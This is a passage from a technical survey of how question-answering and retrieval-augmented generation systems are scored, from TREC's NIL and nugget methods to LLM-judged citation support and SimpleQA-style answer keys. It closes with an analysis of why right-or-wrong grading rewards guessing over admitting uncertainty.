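| IBM Research | 31.3% | 0 | 0 | 230 | 72 | 158 |

Language Computer's system had the highest accuracy by a wide margin. But when Bangor's system gave an answer other than NIL, the answer was correct 84% of the time, compared with 76% for Language Computer's. Bangor's system responded NIL to 58 questions that had an answer in the collection, but it gave fewer than half as many faulty answers as Language Computer's. A user who can easily search again after a NIL, but who would act on a wrong answer, might well prefer Bangor's system.

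Accuracy does not show this difference because a wrong answer and a mistaken NIL both score zero. Abstaining when unsure therefore improves a system's score only on the small share of questions where NIL is right. IBM's run never used NIL and still had the fifth-best accuracy among the groups. Voorhees had observed that a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know" in many applications, and some later benchmarks reflect this by subtracting marks for wrong guesses.

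Performance on these questions was no better a year later. In *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees and Dang report that NIL was the correct answer to 17 of 362 questions. The most accurate run answered NIL 14 times, nine of them correctly. The second most accurate run also gave nine correct NIL answers, but it answered NIL 61 times.

All these figures depend on knowing which questions have no answer. NIST treated a question as unanswerable if its assessors had found no answer and no system returned a correct one. Both checks were needed because in 2001 systems answered some questions for which the assessors had found no answer, and in 2005 the assessors had answers to 18 questions that every system missed. Even a fixed collection of about a million articles could have contained answers that both the assessors and the systems missed. On the live web, an evaluator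 can rarely be sure that no page answers a question.

### Ranking answers by confidence

NIL gave a system only two options, to answer or to abstain. In 2002 the track also asked each system to put its answers to all 500 questions in order, from the one it was most confident about to the one it was least confident about. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, describes the resulting measure, the confidence-weighted score, as a test of whether a system can recognise when it has found a correct answer. For Q questions, the score is

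(1/Q) × Σ (number correct among the first i answers) / i

where i runs from 1 to Q. At each position in the list, the program works out what share of the answers so far are correct, and then it averages those shares.

Suppose two systems, East and West, answer the same five questions and get the same three right. East puts its correct answers first and West puts them last.

| Position | East | Share correct so far | West | Share correct so far |
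|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1/1 | Wrong | 0/1 |
| 2 | Right | 2/2 | Wrong | 0/2 |
| 3 | Right | 3/3 | Right | 1/3 |
| 4 | Wrong | 3/4 | Right | 2/4 |
| 5 | Wrong | 3/5 | Right | 3/5 |
| **Score** | | **0.87** | | **0.29** |

Both systems are 60% accurate. The same answers in random order would score 0.60 on average, so East's ordering contains information about which answers are right, while West's is worse than random.

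The confidence-weighted score also allows a less accurate system to beat a more accurate one. In 2002, a run called exactanswer got 54.2% of the questions right and another called pris2002 got 58.0%, a difference of 19 questions. Exactanswer still scored higher because it was better at ranking its correct answers near the top.

However, the measure uses only the order of the answers, so it doesn't test calibration, which requires stated probabilities. East could assign 99% confidence to its first answer, 95% to its last, and values in between to the others. That would be badly overconfident for a system that gets 60% right, but East would still score 0.87. A system that assigned 60% to every answer would be perfectly calibrated on these five questions, but it could score anywhere from 0.29 to 0.87, depending on how it broke the ties.

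The score also depends heavily on the top of the list. The first answer counts in all 500 shares and the last in only one, so a correct first answer adds about 3,400 times as much to the score as a correct last answer. This makes the score more sensitive to a single assessor's decision than a plain count of correct answers is. The average tau between rankings from different judgment sets was 0.930 for this score, slightly below the 0.945 for the plain count. Voorhees estimated that two runs had to differ by at least 0.07 for the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to fall below 5%. By that standard, three of the leading runs in 2002, including pris2002, were effectively tied.

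### Scoring longer answers with nuggets

The four labels do not work for definition questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", which have no single exact answer. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* reports a pilot of a different method, with 25 questions and eight runs. Definition questions joined the main task in 2003, according to NIST's *Proceedings* for that year.

The assessor first read all the systems' responses and a definition written by the person who had devised the question, and used them to list the nuggets, which were facts small enough that a response either contained each one or didn't. The assessor marked a nugget as vital if a good answer had to include it. A system could include or leave out the rest, later known as okay nuggets, without penalty. Finally, the assessor marked which nuggets each response contained.

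For the question about Reeve, an American actor who was paralysed in a riding accident, the assessor listed six nuggets. One system's response included three of them.

| Nugget | Type | In the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Vital | Yes |
| Accident | Vital | Yes |
| Treatment or therapy | Vital | No |
| Spinal cord injury activist | Okay | Yes |
| Wrote an autobiography | Okay | No |
| Human embryo research activist | Okay | No |

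Recall counts only the vital nuggets, so here it is 2/3. Precision should be the share of facts in the response that belong there, but assessors in a trial found it unworkable to count every fact, so Voorhees used length instead. A response gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, whether vital or okay. Its precision is 1 if it is within the allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by its length.

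The final score combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A higher β gives more weight to recall. The pilot used 5, a value Voorhees calls arbitrary, and the 2004 track used 3. The response about Reeve was allowed 300 characters and used about 170, so its precision was 1. With β at 3, its score is 10 × 1 × 2/3 divided by (9 × 1 + 2/3), or 0.69. If the system had padded the same facts to 600 characters, precision would have halved, but the score would have fallen only to 0.65.

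The formula is seriously limited as a measure of honesty because it penalises extra text for its length, regardless of whether it is true. The system could have added 130 characters of invented biography to its answer about Reeve and kept the same score. The formula penalises a false statement no more than a true but unlisted one of the same length, and it penalises neither within the length allowance. A nugget score therefore needs a separate check for errors.

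### How much assessors disagreed about nuggets

In the pilot, two assessors, one of whom had written the question, independently drew up nuggets for each question and scored every response. All eight systems scored higher with the other assessor, by between 0.035 and 0.109. For example, the best system scored 0.688 with the question writers' judgments and 0.757 with the other assessors'. But only two systems, which had very similar scores, swapped places in the ranking, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.93.

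The nuggets seem to have helped the assessors agree. They had previously given each response overall marks from 0 to 10 for content and organisation, and the two rankings from those marks had a tau of only 0.71. Eight systems are too few for a precise comparison, but much of the earlier disagreement came from different ideas of good organisation, which the nugget method did not assess.

The ranking depended on β. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, system G, whose answers averaged about 165 characters, rose from fourth place to first. System B, whose answers averaged about 1,240, fell from sixth to last. Two evaluators could agree on every nugget and still disagree about which system was best if one preferred brief answers and the other thorough ones.

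Later rounds showed that the scores were noisy. With 50 definition questions in 2003, two runs had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that one was better, and relatively few differed by that much. In 2004 some teams submitted pairs of runs with identical answers to these questions. NIST had the same assessor judge all the runs for a question, but the two runs in one pair still received different scores on 12 of the 64 questions. These differences largely cancelled out, so the average scores within any pair differed by at most 0.012.

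A person did not match the assessors' choices closely either. In 2005 the University of Maryland submitted a run in which a human wrote down what seemed to be good nuggets for each question. It scored 0.299, higher than the best automatic run's 0.248 but far below 1. Voorhees and Dang suggest that people may differ greatly in what they find interesting. They also warn against treating 0.299 as a ceiling for systems, because the human run's answers were short and sometimes repeated facts from earlier questions, which the rules excluded. Still, a low nugget score may be partly due to the system choosing different facts from the assessor.

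### Why answer judgments were hard to reuse

Even short answers rarely match word for word, and a program cannot easily tell whether a small change in wording makes an answer wrong. The judgment also depends on the accompanying document, so "Jack Johnson" can be correct with one article and unsupported with another.

As a partial solution, NIST released a list of documents known to support the answer to each question, along with answer patterns, which are text-matching rules that accept known forms of the answer. Researchers used these files to score new systems, although the organisers had never intended them as a test collection.

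Lin tested how well the files worked. A person found answers to the first 100 questions from 2002 by hand, so the run should have scored close to 1, but its automatic strict score was 0.53. Many of the person's answers came from documents that supported them but were missing from NIST's list.

Lin also repeated Zobel's test of removing a run's own contributions from the judgments. Removing them had made little difference in document retrieval, but the top-scoring question answering run of 2003 dropped from first place to seventh, with its score falling from 0.649 to 0.446. Better systems generally lost more, presumably because they had found more of the supporting documents themselves.

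The main reason is that the pools were shallow. By then each run contributed only one answer and one document per question, compared with 100 documents per topic in document retrieval. NIST's lists averaged about four supporting documents per question. In 2002 about a fifth of the teams also relied entirely on a document ranking provided by NIST, which made the pools less varied.

Searching for the known answer finds more supporting documents, but not all of them. One of Lin's examples is an article dated Thursday, 20 January 1994, which mentions that Friday is the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death. It supports the answer "21 January 1924" without containing that date, so a search for "Lenin" and "1924" would miss it. A system that worked out the date from this article would get no credit.

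Reusing the answer judgments in the files could also put new systems in the wrong order, because it did not lower all their scores equally. Lin tested this by removing the contributions of two runs at a time. Of the 2,211 pairs of runs from 2002, 230 were ranked in the wrong order. The official scores differed by more than 0.05 in 48 of those pairs, and by 0.254 in one.

Nugget lists are easier to reuse, but each comes from one assessor's reading of one set of responses, so a new system may include a good fact that isn't on the list. Someone also has to look for the nuggets in each new response, although later evaluations have used language models for part of this work.

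## How TREC judges cited answers written by language models

TREC returned to written answers in 2024 with its retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track. Systems now write several paragraphs instead of a name or a date, and they cite sources for individual sentences. Assessors check whether the cited text supports each sentence and, separately, whether the answer contains the facts it should. Both checks are slow, so the organisers have also had language models do them, which allows a direct comparison of human and automatic scores.

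### The collection and the tasks

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that the 2024 collection has about 113.5 million passages cut from roughly 11 million web pages. Each passage is about ten sentences long and shares half of them with the next passage. Because the text stays fixed, an assessor can read exactly what a system cited, even if the live web page has since changed.

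The 301 queries came from recent Bing search logs. The organisers chose queries that needed long answers, such as "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". Their site for the TREC RAG Track describes three tasks. In the retrieval task, systems only rank passages. In the augmented generation task, every system writes from the same list of passages, so any difference between answers comes from the writing. In the full task, each system finds its own passages and writes its own answers.

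Answers could be up to 400 words long. Systems had to split each answer into sentences and list from zero to 20 supporting passages for each sentence.

### Support labels and scores

For each sentence and cited passage, an assessor chooses one of three labels:

- *Full support* (weight 1): the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- *Partial support* (weight 0.5): the passage supports some of it but not the rest.
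- *No support* (weight 0): the passage supports none of it.

Two scores combine these weights. They are based on the citation precision and recall that Liu, Zhang and Liang proposed in a 2023 audit of public search products.

Weighted precision = sum of the weights / number of citations

Weighted recall = sum of the weights / number of sentences

In the organisers' example of a three-sentence answer, one passage partially supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. The weights add up to 1.5, so weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The uncited sentence lowers recall but not precision.

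NIST lacked the resources to judge up to 20 passages for every sentence, and the organisers preferred to cover more queries, so assessors read only the first passage cited for each sentence. This is a sensible choice for ranking systems, but it means the two scores miss much of what they were designed to measure.

When TREC judges only one citation per sentence, an answer's weighted recall equals its weighted precision multiplied by the share of its sentences that have a citation. The run ldilab_gpt_4o scored 0.698 for weighted precision and 0.445 for weighted recall, which implies that more than a third of its sentences had no citation.

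Thakur and colleagues intended precision to discourage needless citations, but it can't if assessors check only the first. A system could then follow one good citation with nineteen irrelevant ones without lowering its precision.

The rule can also be too harsh. In one answer about the singer Taylor Swift's relationships, a sentence makes several claims about John Mayer and cites three passages. The first passage mentions the age gap and Mayer's reputation, but not that Swift felt taken advantage of, so the sentence received a rating of partial support. The other two passages may have contained the rest, but nobody judged them.

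### How GPT-4o's labels compared with the assessors'

Thakur and colleagues compared human and automatic labels on 45 runs and 36 queries. For 22 of the queries, assessors chose labels from scratch. For the other 14, they first saw the label from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

When assessors worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. Two judges who used the labels in the same proportions but at random would agree on about 34%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. When assessors saw the model's label first, exact agreement was 72%. The assessors may have deferred to the label in front of them, so the higher agreement doesn't show that GPT-4o was right more often. The queries also differed, which may explain some of the increase.

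GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. These are the shares of each label when assessors worked from scratch, with the average weight they imply:

| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |
| **Average weight** | **0.53** | **0.64** |

Given the same sentences and cited passages, the assessors labeled 35% of the pairs as having no support at all, and the model labeled 18% that way.

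Human and automatic rankings of the runs agreed more closely. Kendall's tau between them was above 0.79 for both precision and recall, whether or not the human assessors could see the model's labels. At a tau of 0.79, the two rankings order about one pair of runs in ten differently. This agreement is good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but it is below the 0.9 that Voorhees suggested for treating two rankings as equivalent.

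### Re-judging the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues also tried to find out whether GPT-4o or the assessor was right when they disagreed. They had another person label a random sample of 537 disagreements from scratch, about 15 per query, and gave the same sample to another language model, Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each new judge and each of the two original ones.

| New judge | Original assessments | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with NIST's assessor |
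|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | From scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Independent person | Model's label shown | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Model's label shown | 0.46 | −0.06 |

For the queries that assessors had judged from scratch, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the sampled pairs and with NIST's assessor on 31%. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges.

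GPT-4o and the assessor never agree in this sample, so each time the new judge agrees with GPT-4o, it disagrees with the assessor. The new judge's kappas with GPT-4o and with the assessor therefore can't both be high, and a kappa near zero doesn't mean that NIST's assessors labelled at random.

The sample also leaves out the 56% of pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o gave the same label. If the independent person had accepted all those shared labels, their agreement over the whole set would have been about 78% with GPT-4o and 70% with the assessor. The true figures are probably lower, but the gap would still be about nine percentage points (0.44 × 20), because a third judge must agree with both or with neither when the two labels match. That is a modest advantage for GPT-4o, and much smaller than the kappas suggest.

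This evidence also depends on one independent judge, who chose full support for half of the sample. NIST's assessors had chosen no support for 47% of it, so a stricter judge might have agreed with them more often. Llama's agreement with GPT-4o is even weaker evidence, because both models labelled about half the sample as partial support and may share a tendency to choose that label.

Both GPT-4o and the assessors made clear mistakes. GPT-4o treated police and security specialists as the same thing, and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence. Assessors missed statements in the middle of a passage. One answer said that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the assessor chose "no support" although the cited passage gives both ages. In other cases, assessors chose "full support" for claims that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already knew or believed them.

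### Nuggets written and matched by a model

Support scores don't measure completeness, so the RAG track also revived the nugget method from TREC's question answering track. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, a program that uses a language model to write the nuggets and look for them in answers.

The program starts with passages that an assessor or a model has judged at least related to the query. GPT-4o reads them in turn and updates a list of up to 30 facts, called nuggets, each no more than 12 words long. It then labels each nugget vital or okay. To score an answer, it labels each nugget as fully contained in the answer, partly contained or missing. These three labels are also called support, partial support and no support, but they show how well an answer covers the list of facts, not whether a citation supports its sentence.

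For the query about African rulers, the model's list of nuggets included "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms". After an assessor edited the list, it included a nugget about alliances with European traders. Both facts could belong in a good answer, but an answer with only one of them would score differently on the two lists.

Pradeep and colleagues found strong agreement between fully automatic and human scores when they averaged each run's scores over all its queries. Agreement was stronger when people made the nuggets and the model only matched them. It was weaker for individual queries, so the method is better for comparing systems than for finding out why one answer failed. GPT-4o seemed stricter than NIST's assessors in matching nuggets but was more lenient in judging citations, so an evaluator can't correct GPT-4o's scores with a single adjustment for leniency.

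### One run under different judges

In 2025 the track replaced short queries with 105 longer ones, called narratives. A model wrote each narrative from a group of related search queries (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). One is about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and also about equipment, training and mindset. NIST's assessors picked 22 of the 105 to judge, according to their own preference, and the support scores cover only 17.

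The main completeness score, called strict vital, is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully contains. The organisers computed it in four ways, with varying amounts of human work. The four scores for the same answers from Kun-Third, a run by a team at RMIT University in Australia, show how much the choice of method matters. The last column gives the run's rank among the 20 runs scored by the most manual method.

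| How the nuggets were made | Who matched them | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models wrote them and assessors edited them | Assessors | 0.39 | 1st |
| Models wrote them and assessors edited them | Model | 0.48 | 2nd |
| Models wrote them from passages that assessors had judged | Model | 0.49 | 5th |
| Models wrote them from passages that models had judged | Model | 0.43 | Joint 1st |

Using the same edited nuggets, the model credited Kun-Third with 48% of the vital facts, while the assessors credited it with 39%. All 20 runs scored higher when the model did the matching. In 2024 GPT-4o had seemed stricter than people at this task, but the 2025 track used GPT-4.1 and different queries, so even the direction of the bias may change from year to year.

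The fully automatic score, 0.43, is closer to the most manual score than either of the two in between. This looks like luck, because Upadhyay and colleagues found that, across all the runs, the fully automatic strict vital scores agreed least with the manual ones. Errors in choosing passages, writing nuggets and matching them can partly cancel for one system and add up for another.

Models wrote the first draft of the nuggets in all of these settings, so none is entirely manual. The score also depends on the unit being scored. Upadhyay and colleagues also split each narrative into parts and counted a part as covered if the answer fully contained at least one of its nuggets. When assessors did the matching, Kun-Third covered 70% of the parts.

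Kun-Third's citation scores also depended on the judge. Assessors gave it 0.36 for both weighted precision and weighted recall, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B model gave it 0.50 for both. Precision and recall are equal because Kun-Third cited a passage for every judged sentence.

The run with the most complete answers was in the lower half of the field on the assessors' support scores. The run with the best-supported answers, no-llm-refined, scored 0.84 for support but only 0.06 for vital nuggets, the lowest of the 20 runs. Its name suggests that it did at least part of the work without a language model. If it copied sentences from the passages, that would explain the high support score.

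A sentence can also get full support without telling the reader much. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, a sentence gets full support although it only says that the societal impact of sports is "multi-faceted" and lists four of the topics in the narrative, which adds almost nothing to the question.

### The 2026 track

NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 lists seven tracks, including the RAG track and a new one that tests automatic judges. It also forbids participants from basing advertising claims on TREC results. Papers by participating teams include details of the RAG track and some official scores.

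The collection is now ClimbMix, which *CMASS* (2026) describes as a mixture of text for training language models, with 553 million documents. There are 119 narratives, and answers can have up to 1,024 words. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sentence can have at most three citations, with the strongest first, and that the organisers removed the task that gave every system the same passages. Without that task, it is harder to tell whether a poor answer comes from poor retrieval or poor writing.

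The Irankhah team raised its system's citation precision without changing the text of the answers. A model checked each citation and deleted those it labelled unsupported. On practice queries, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 by the team's automatic check, while recall stayed at 0.731. In the submitted run, 1,948 of 8,003 sentences had no citation, so a reader would find fewer bad citations but also many claims with no source to check.

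NIST judged the 2026 answers in two batches. For 17 narratives, people listed what a good answer should contain. For another 25, the organisers used two such lists of "nuggets", one written by people and one by AutoNuggetizer. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol matched the answers against all three lists. The table shows strict vital scores for two RMIT-ADM+S runs and the track median.

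| Run | Human list, 17 narratives | Human nuggets, 25 narratives | Automatic nuggets, same 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| brief-hybrid | 0.892 | 0.691 | 0.644 |
| owa-glm5 | 0.853 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| Track median | 0.716 | 0.488 | 0.155 |

On the 25 narratives, changing the list barely affected brief-hybrid but cut the median by two-thirds. The run from Irankhah and colleagues fell from 0.461 to 0.077. They attribute the higher figure to human assessment, but if a model did the matching both times, as Zendel and colleagues report, the difference must come from the nuggets. Answer length may be part of the reason, since longer answers tended to score higher on all three lists, most strongly on the automatic one.

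Assessors also compared answers side by side, and their preferences did not always follow the nugget scores. In the batch of 17, they preferred owa-glm5 to another RMIT run, sol-research-first, on 13 narratives, although owa-glm5's answers contained fewer of the listed facts. Its answers were easier to read, but Zendel and colleagues could not establish that this was why assessors preferred them. In the other batch, assessors preferred sol-research-first, but the difference was not statistically significant. In tests before submission, Zendel and colleagues found that automatic side-by-side judgments missed weak citations that a separate check caught.

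### ARGUE and the sentences that need no citation

The RAG track's weighted recall gives zero to every uncited sentence, including those that introduce the answer or summarize earlier parts of it. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) proposes ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation), a framework that first checks whether a sentence needs a citation.

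A request in ARGUE describes the subject, the reader and what the reader already knows. An assessor writes the nuggets as questions, lists acceptable answers and links each answer to the documents that contain it. A report gets credit for a nugget only if it gives an acceptable answer and cites a document that supports that answer.

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) summarises the scoring as eight yes-or-no judgments that lead to two measures, nugget recall and sentence precision. Each sentence ends up in one of these groups:

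| Sentence | Effect on precision |
|---|---|
| The cited document does not support it | Penalty |
| The cited document supports it and it answers a nugget question | Credit |
| The cited document supports it but it answers no nugget question | Ignored |
| It has no citation and needs none | Ignored |
| It needs a citation but has none, and the claim is new | Penalty |
| It needs a citation but has none, and the claim is a repeat | Ignored |
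| It says that the documents lack some information, and a nugget confirms this | Credit |
| It says that the documents lack some information, but no nugget confirms this | Penalty |

Mayfield and colleagues score a 16-sentence report responding to a request about the highest-grossing films. They credit five sentences, penalize none and exclude the other 11 from the precision calculation, so precision is 5/5, or 100%. Three of the credited sentences answer the same nugget question, so the five sentences answer only three of the five nugget questions, and recall is 60%.

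Only seven of the 16 sentences have a citation. All seven citations are good, so under the RAG track's rules the same report would have a weighted precision of 1 but a weighted recall of 7/16, or 0.44. The assessor also made some generous decisions, excluding four uncited sentences as repeats, including one that says a re-release was meant to entice "both existing and new audiences". A stricter assessor who penalised all four would put precision at 5/9, or about 56%.

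ARGUE can also reward a system for stating that the documents don't answer part of a request. If someone asks how much Hillary's oxygen equipment weighed and no document gives the figure, the assessor can write a nugget for the missing information. A report then earns credit for stating that the documents don't give the weight, but would get a penalty for claiming that they don't give the date of the climb, because they do. This is more precise than the old NIL response, which covered a whole question, but the assessor still has to establish that the information is missing.

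### ARGUE in practice

RAGTIME, a TREC track on writing reports from news articles, uses a version of ARGUE. Its 2025 collection has about a million articles each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Under the rules described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), a sentence counts as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it on its own. Partial support gets no credit, because the label doesn't record which part of the sentence lacks support.

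The next table applies the RAG track's 2024 rule and RAGTIME's rule to the sentence "Hillary and Tenzing first climbed Everest on 29 May 1953".

| Pages cited, in order | RAG track weight | RAGTIME |
|---|---|---|
| A page with the names and the date | 1 | Supported |
| The same page, then an irrelevant one | 1 | Not supported |
| An irrelevant page, then the page with the names and the date | 0 | Not supported |
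| A page with only the names, then one with only the date | 0.5 | Not supported |

In the last row, the two pages together establish the whole sentence, but the sentence doesn't get full credit under either rule. This could matter a lot for language models used as search systems, because one of the main reasons to use them is to combine facts from several pages.

RAGTIME needed 25,032 support judgments, but assessors made only 17,071 because of an error in distributing the work. GPT-5 Mini made the other 7,961, almost a third. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, its precision and recall were both about 81%. Lawrie and colleagues report similar agreement when they checked some of the assessors' work themselves. Errors in the support judgments also affect the completeness score, because a nugget counts only if the sentence containing it has support.

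Otherwise, people judged the shorter reports, which could be up to 2,000 characters. For the longer ones, of up to 10,000, the organisers used Auto-ARGUE, in which a language model makes the ARGUE judgments. Auto-ARGUE still relies on nuggets written by people, so *DoGMaTiQ* calls the results only partially automated. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) examines how much systems can gain from knowing the secret details of such an evaluation. The organisers of ACL's 2026 *Shared Task* on report generation planned to run Auto-ARGUE with several language models to see how much the models agree.

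### Truth, source quality and hedging

Support scoring does not check whether the documents are true. Mayfield and colleagues explicitly assume that documents are truthful and leave checking them to others. A false date copied from the travel blog would therefore pass, as it would have in TREC's older question answering track. If the nuggets came from the same blog, the date might also earn credit for completeness.

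The scores also do not reflect the quality of a source. Assessors in the Health Misinformation track rated each page's credibility, but the RAG track's 2025 relevance grades measure only how many parts of a narrative a passage covers. Some of the passages behind the answer about Taylor Swift are celebrity gossip, including one that quotes an unnamed source. A claim gets the same weight whether its source is such a passage or an interview with the person concerned.

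The labels also don't distinguish a passage that contradicts a sentence from one that doesn't mention the subject, though a contradiction matters much more to a reader. If a sentence gives the climbers' names and the right date but cites the blog, which supports the names and contradicts the date, it gets partial support. It would get the same label if the blog gave no date.

The labels don't cover hedging either. One passage says that the age gap "reportedly strained" Swift's relationship with Mayer, and an answer that drops "reportedly" makes the claim sound more certain. Assessors must judge whether the passage supports the information in the sentence, but their instructions don't mention certainty, so one assessor might choose full support and another partial. An answer that casts doubt on something the sources establish gets no separate penalty for it. If a system honestly writes that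 its sources conflict but attaches no citation to that sentence, its weighted recall falls.

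## Benchmarks that grade answers against an answer key

In TREC, a person or a substitute model has to study every new answer. It takes less work to ask only questions that have one short, settled answer, write that answer down in advance, and have a language model check whether each response matches it. The same answer key then works for any number of new systems, which was never quite true of TREC's old files of short answers. These benchmarks also test correctness, because a response has to match the key. The wrong date for the ascent of Everest would fail even if a page supported it, whereas TREC's old rule would have accepted it.

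### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 with the paper *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, so the annotators who wrote them had to ask "which city" instead of "where". They kept a question only if at least one response from four OpenAI models was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% were faulty, mostly because they were ambiguous, had more than one right answer, or had conflicting answers in reputable sources.

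A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk also scored is graded incorrect, because it contradicts the answer key even though the claim is hedged.

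In SimpleQA's 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o was therefore wrong on 60.8% of the questions and Claude on 36.1%, but GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 against 35.0. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* correct answers, *a* attempts and *n* questions, it simplifies to 2c/(n + a).

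This formula can reward guessing. One more guess adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. At GPT-4o's F-score, a guess with a 20% chance of being right raises the expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

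SimpleQA also had quality problems, such as including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the benchmark to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources, and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. It also replaced many exact numbers in the answer key with ranges. For example, the original grader marked 8,333 wrong for a count of UN volunteers because the key was 8,282, but the new grader accepts it.

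The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw its F-score change as Haas and colleagues revised the benchmark. The score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 while they corrected the answer key and loosened the requirements for numerical answers. It fell to 55.6 when they removed questions that all the leading models they checked could answer, to leave room for improvement. The score depends partly on how hard they chose to make the test, so it doesn't measure the share of facts a model knows or the share of users who get a right answer.

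In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on SimpleQA Verified without tools, at 55.6, followed by GPT-5 at 52.3. Haas and colleagues report that performance is nearly perfect with tools, so the benchmark measures memory and is of little use for comparing search systems.

### Questions that need a search

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's makers confirmed that the questions could not be solved by ChatGPT, with or without browsing, or by an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long, repeated searches.

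Scores from live web search are hard to compare, however, because the results change over time and an evaluator can't easily tell whether a wrong answer came from the search engine or the model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) therefore replaces the web with a fixed set of documents. *CORE* (2026), which tests a search agent on *BrowseComp-Plus*, reports that the benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with judgments of which documents contain the evidence for each answer. As in a traditional test collection, these judgments let evaluators score retrieval separately from the answer. The collection is somewhat artificial, though, because its builders put in the supporting documents, along with misleading ones chosen to resemble them. A harder version uses the same questions with ClimbMix, the far larger collection behind TREC's 2026 RAG track.

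In FACTS Search, Google DeepMind instead has every model search the live web through the same search engine, Brave. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and the suite of factuality tests it belongs to. People wrote 328 of the 1,884 questions, and programs generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts, often by chaining facts together. One question asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). Three raters had to agree that each answer was correct, was the only possible answer and was unlikely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues then removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

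Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in December 2025, at 83.8%, followed by GPT-5 at 77.7%. Google's models helped write and filter the questions and grade the answers. The filtering probably disadvantaged Gemini models, since it removed questions that earlier versions could answer. The grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could in theory favour other Gemini models, but it has limited scope to do so because it only matches short answers to a key.

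### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both score zero on accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is an important reason models keep making things up.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

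Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that declines, and a company that chooses models by their scores will choose the one that guesses.

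They propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and scoring it accordingly:

- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

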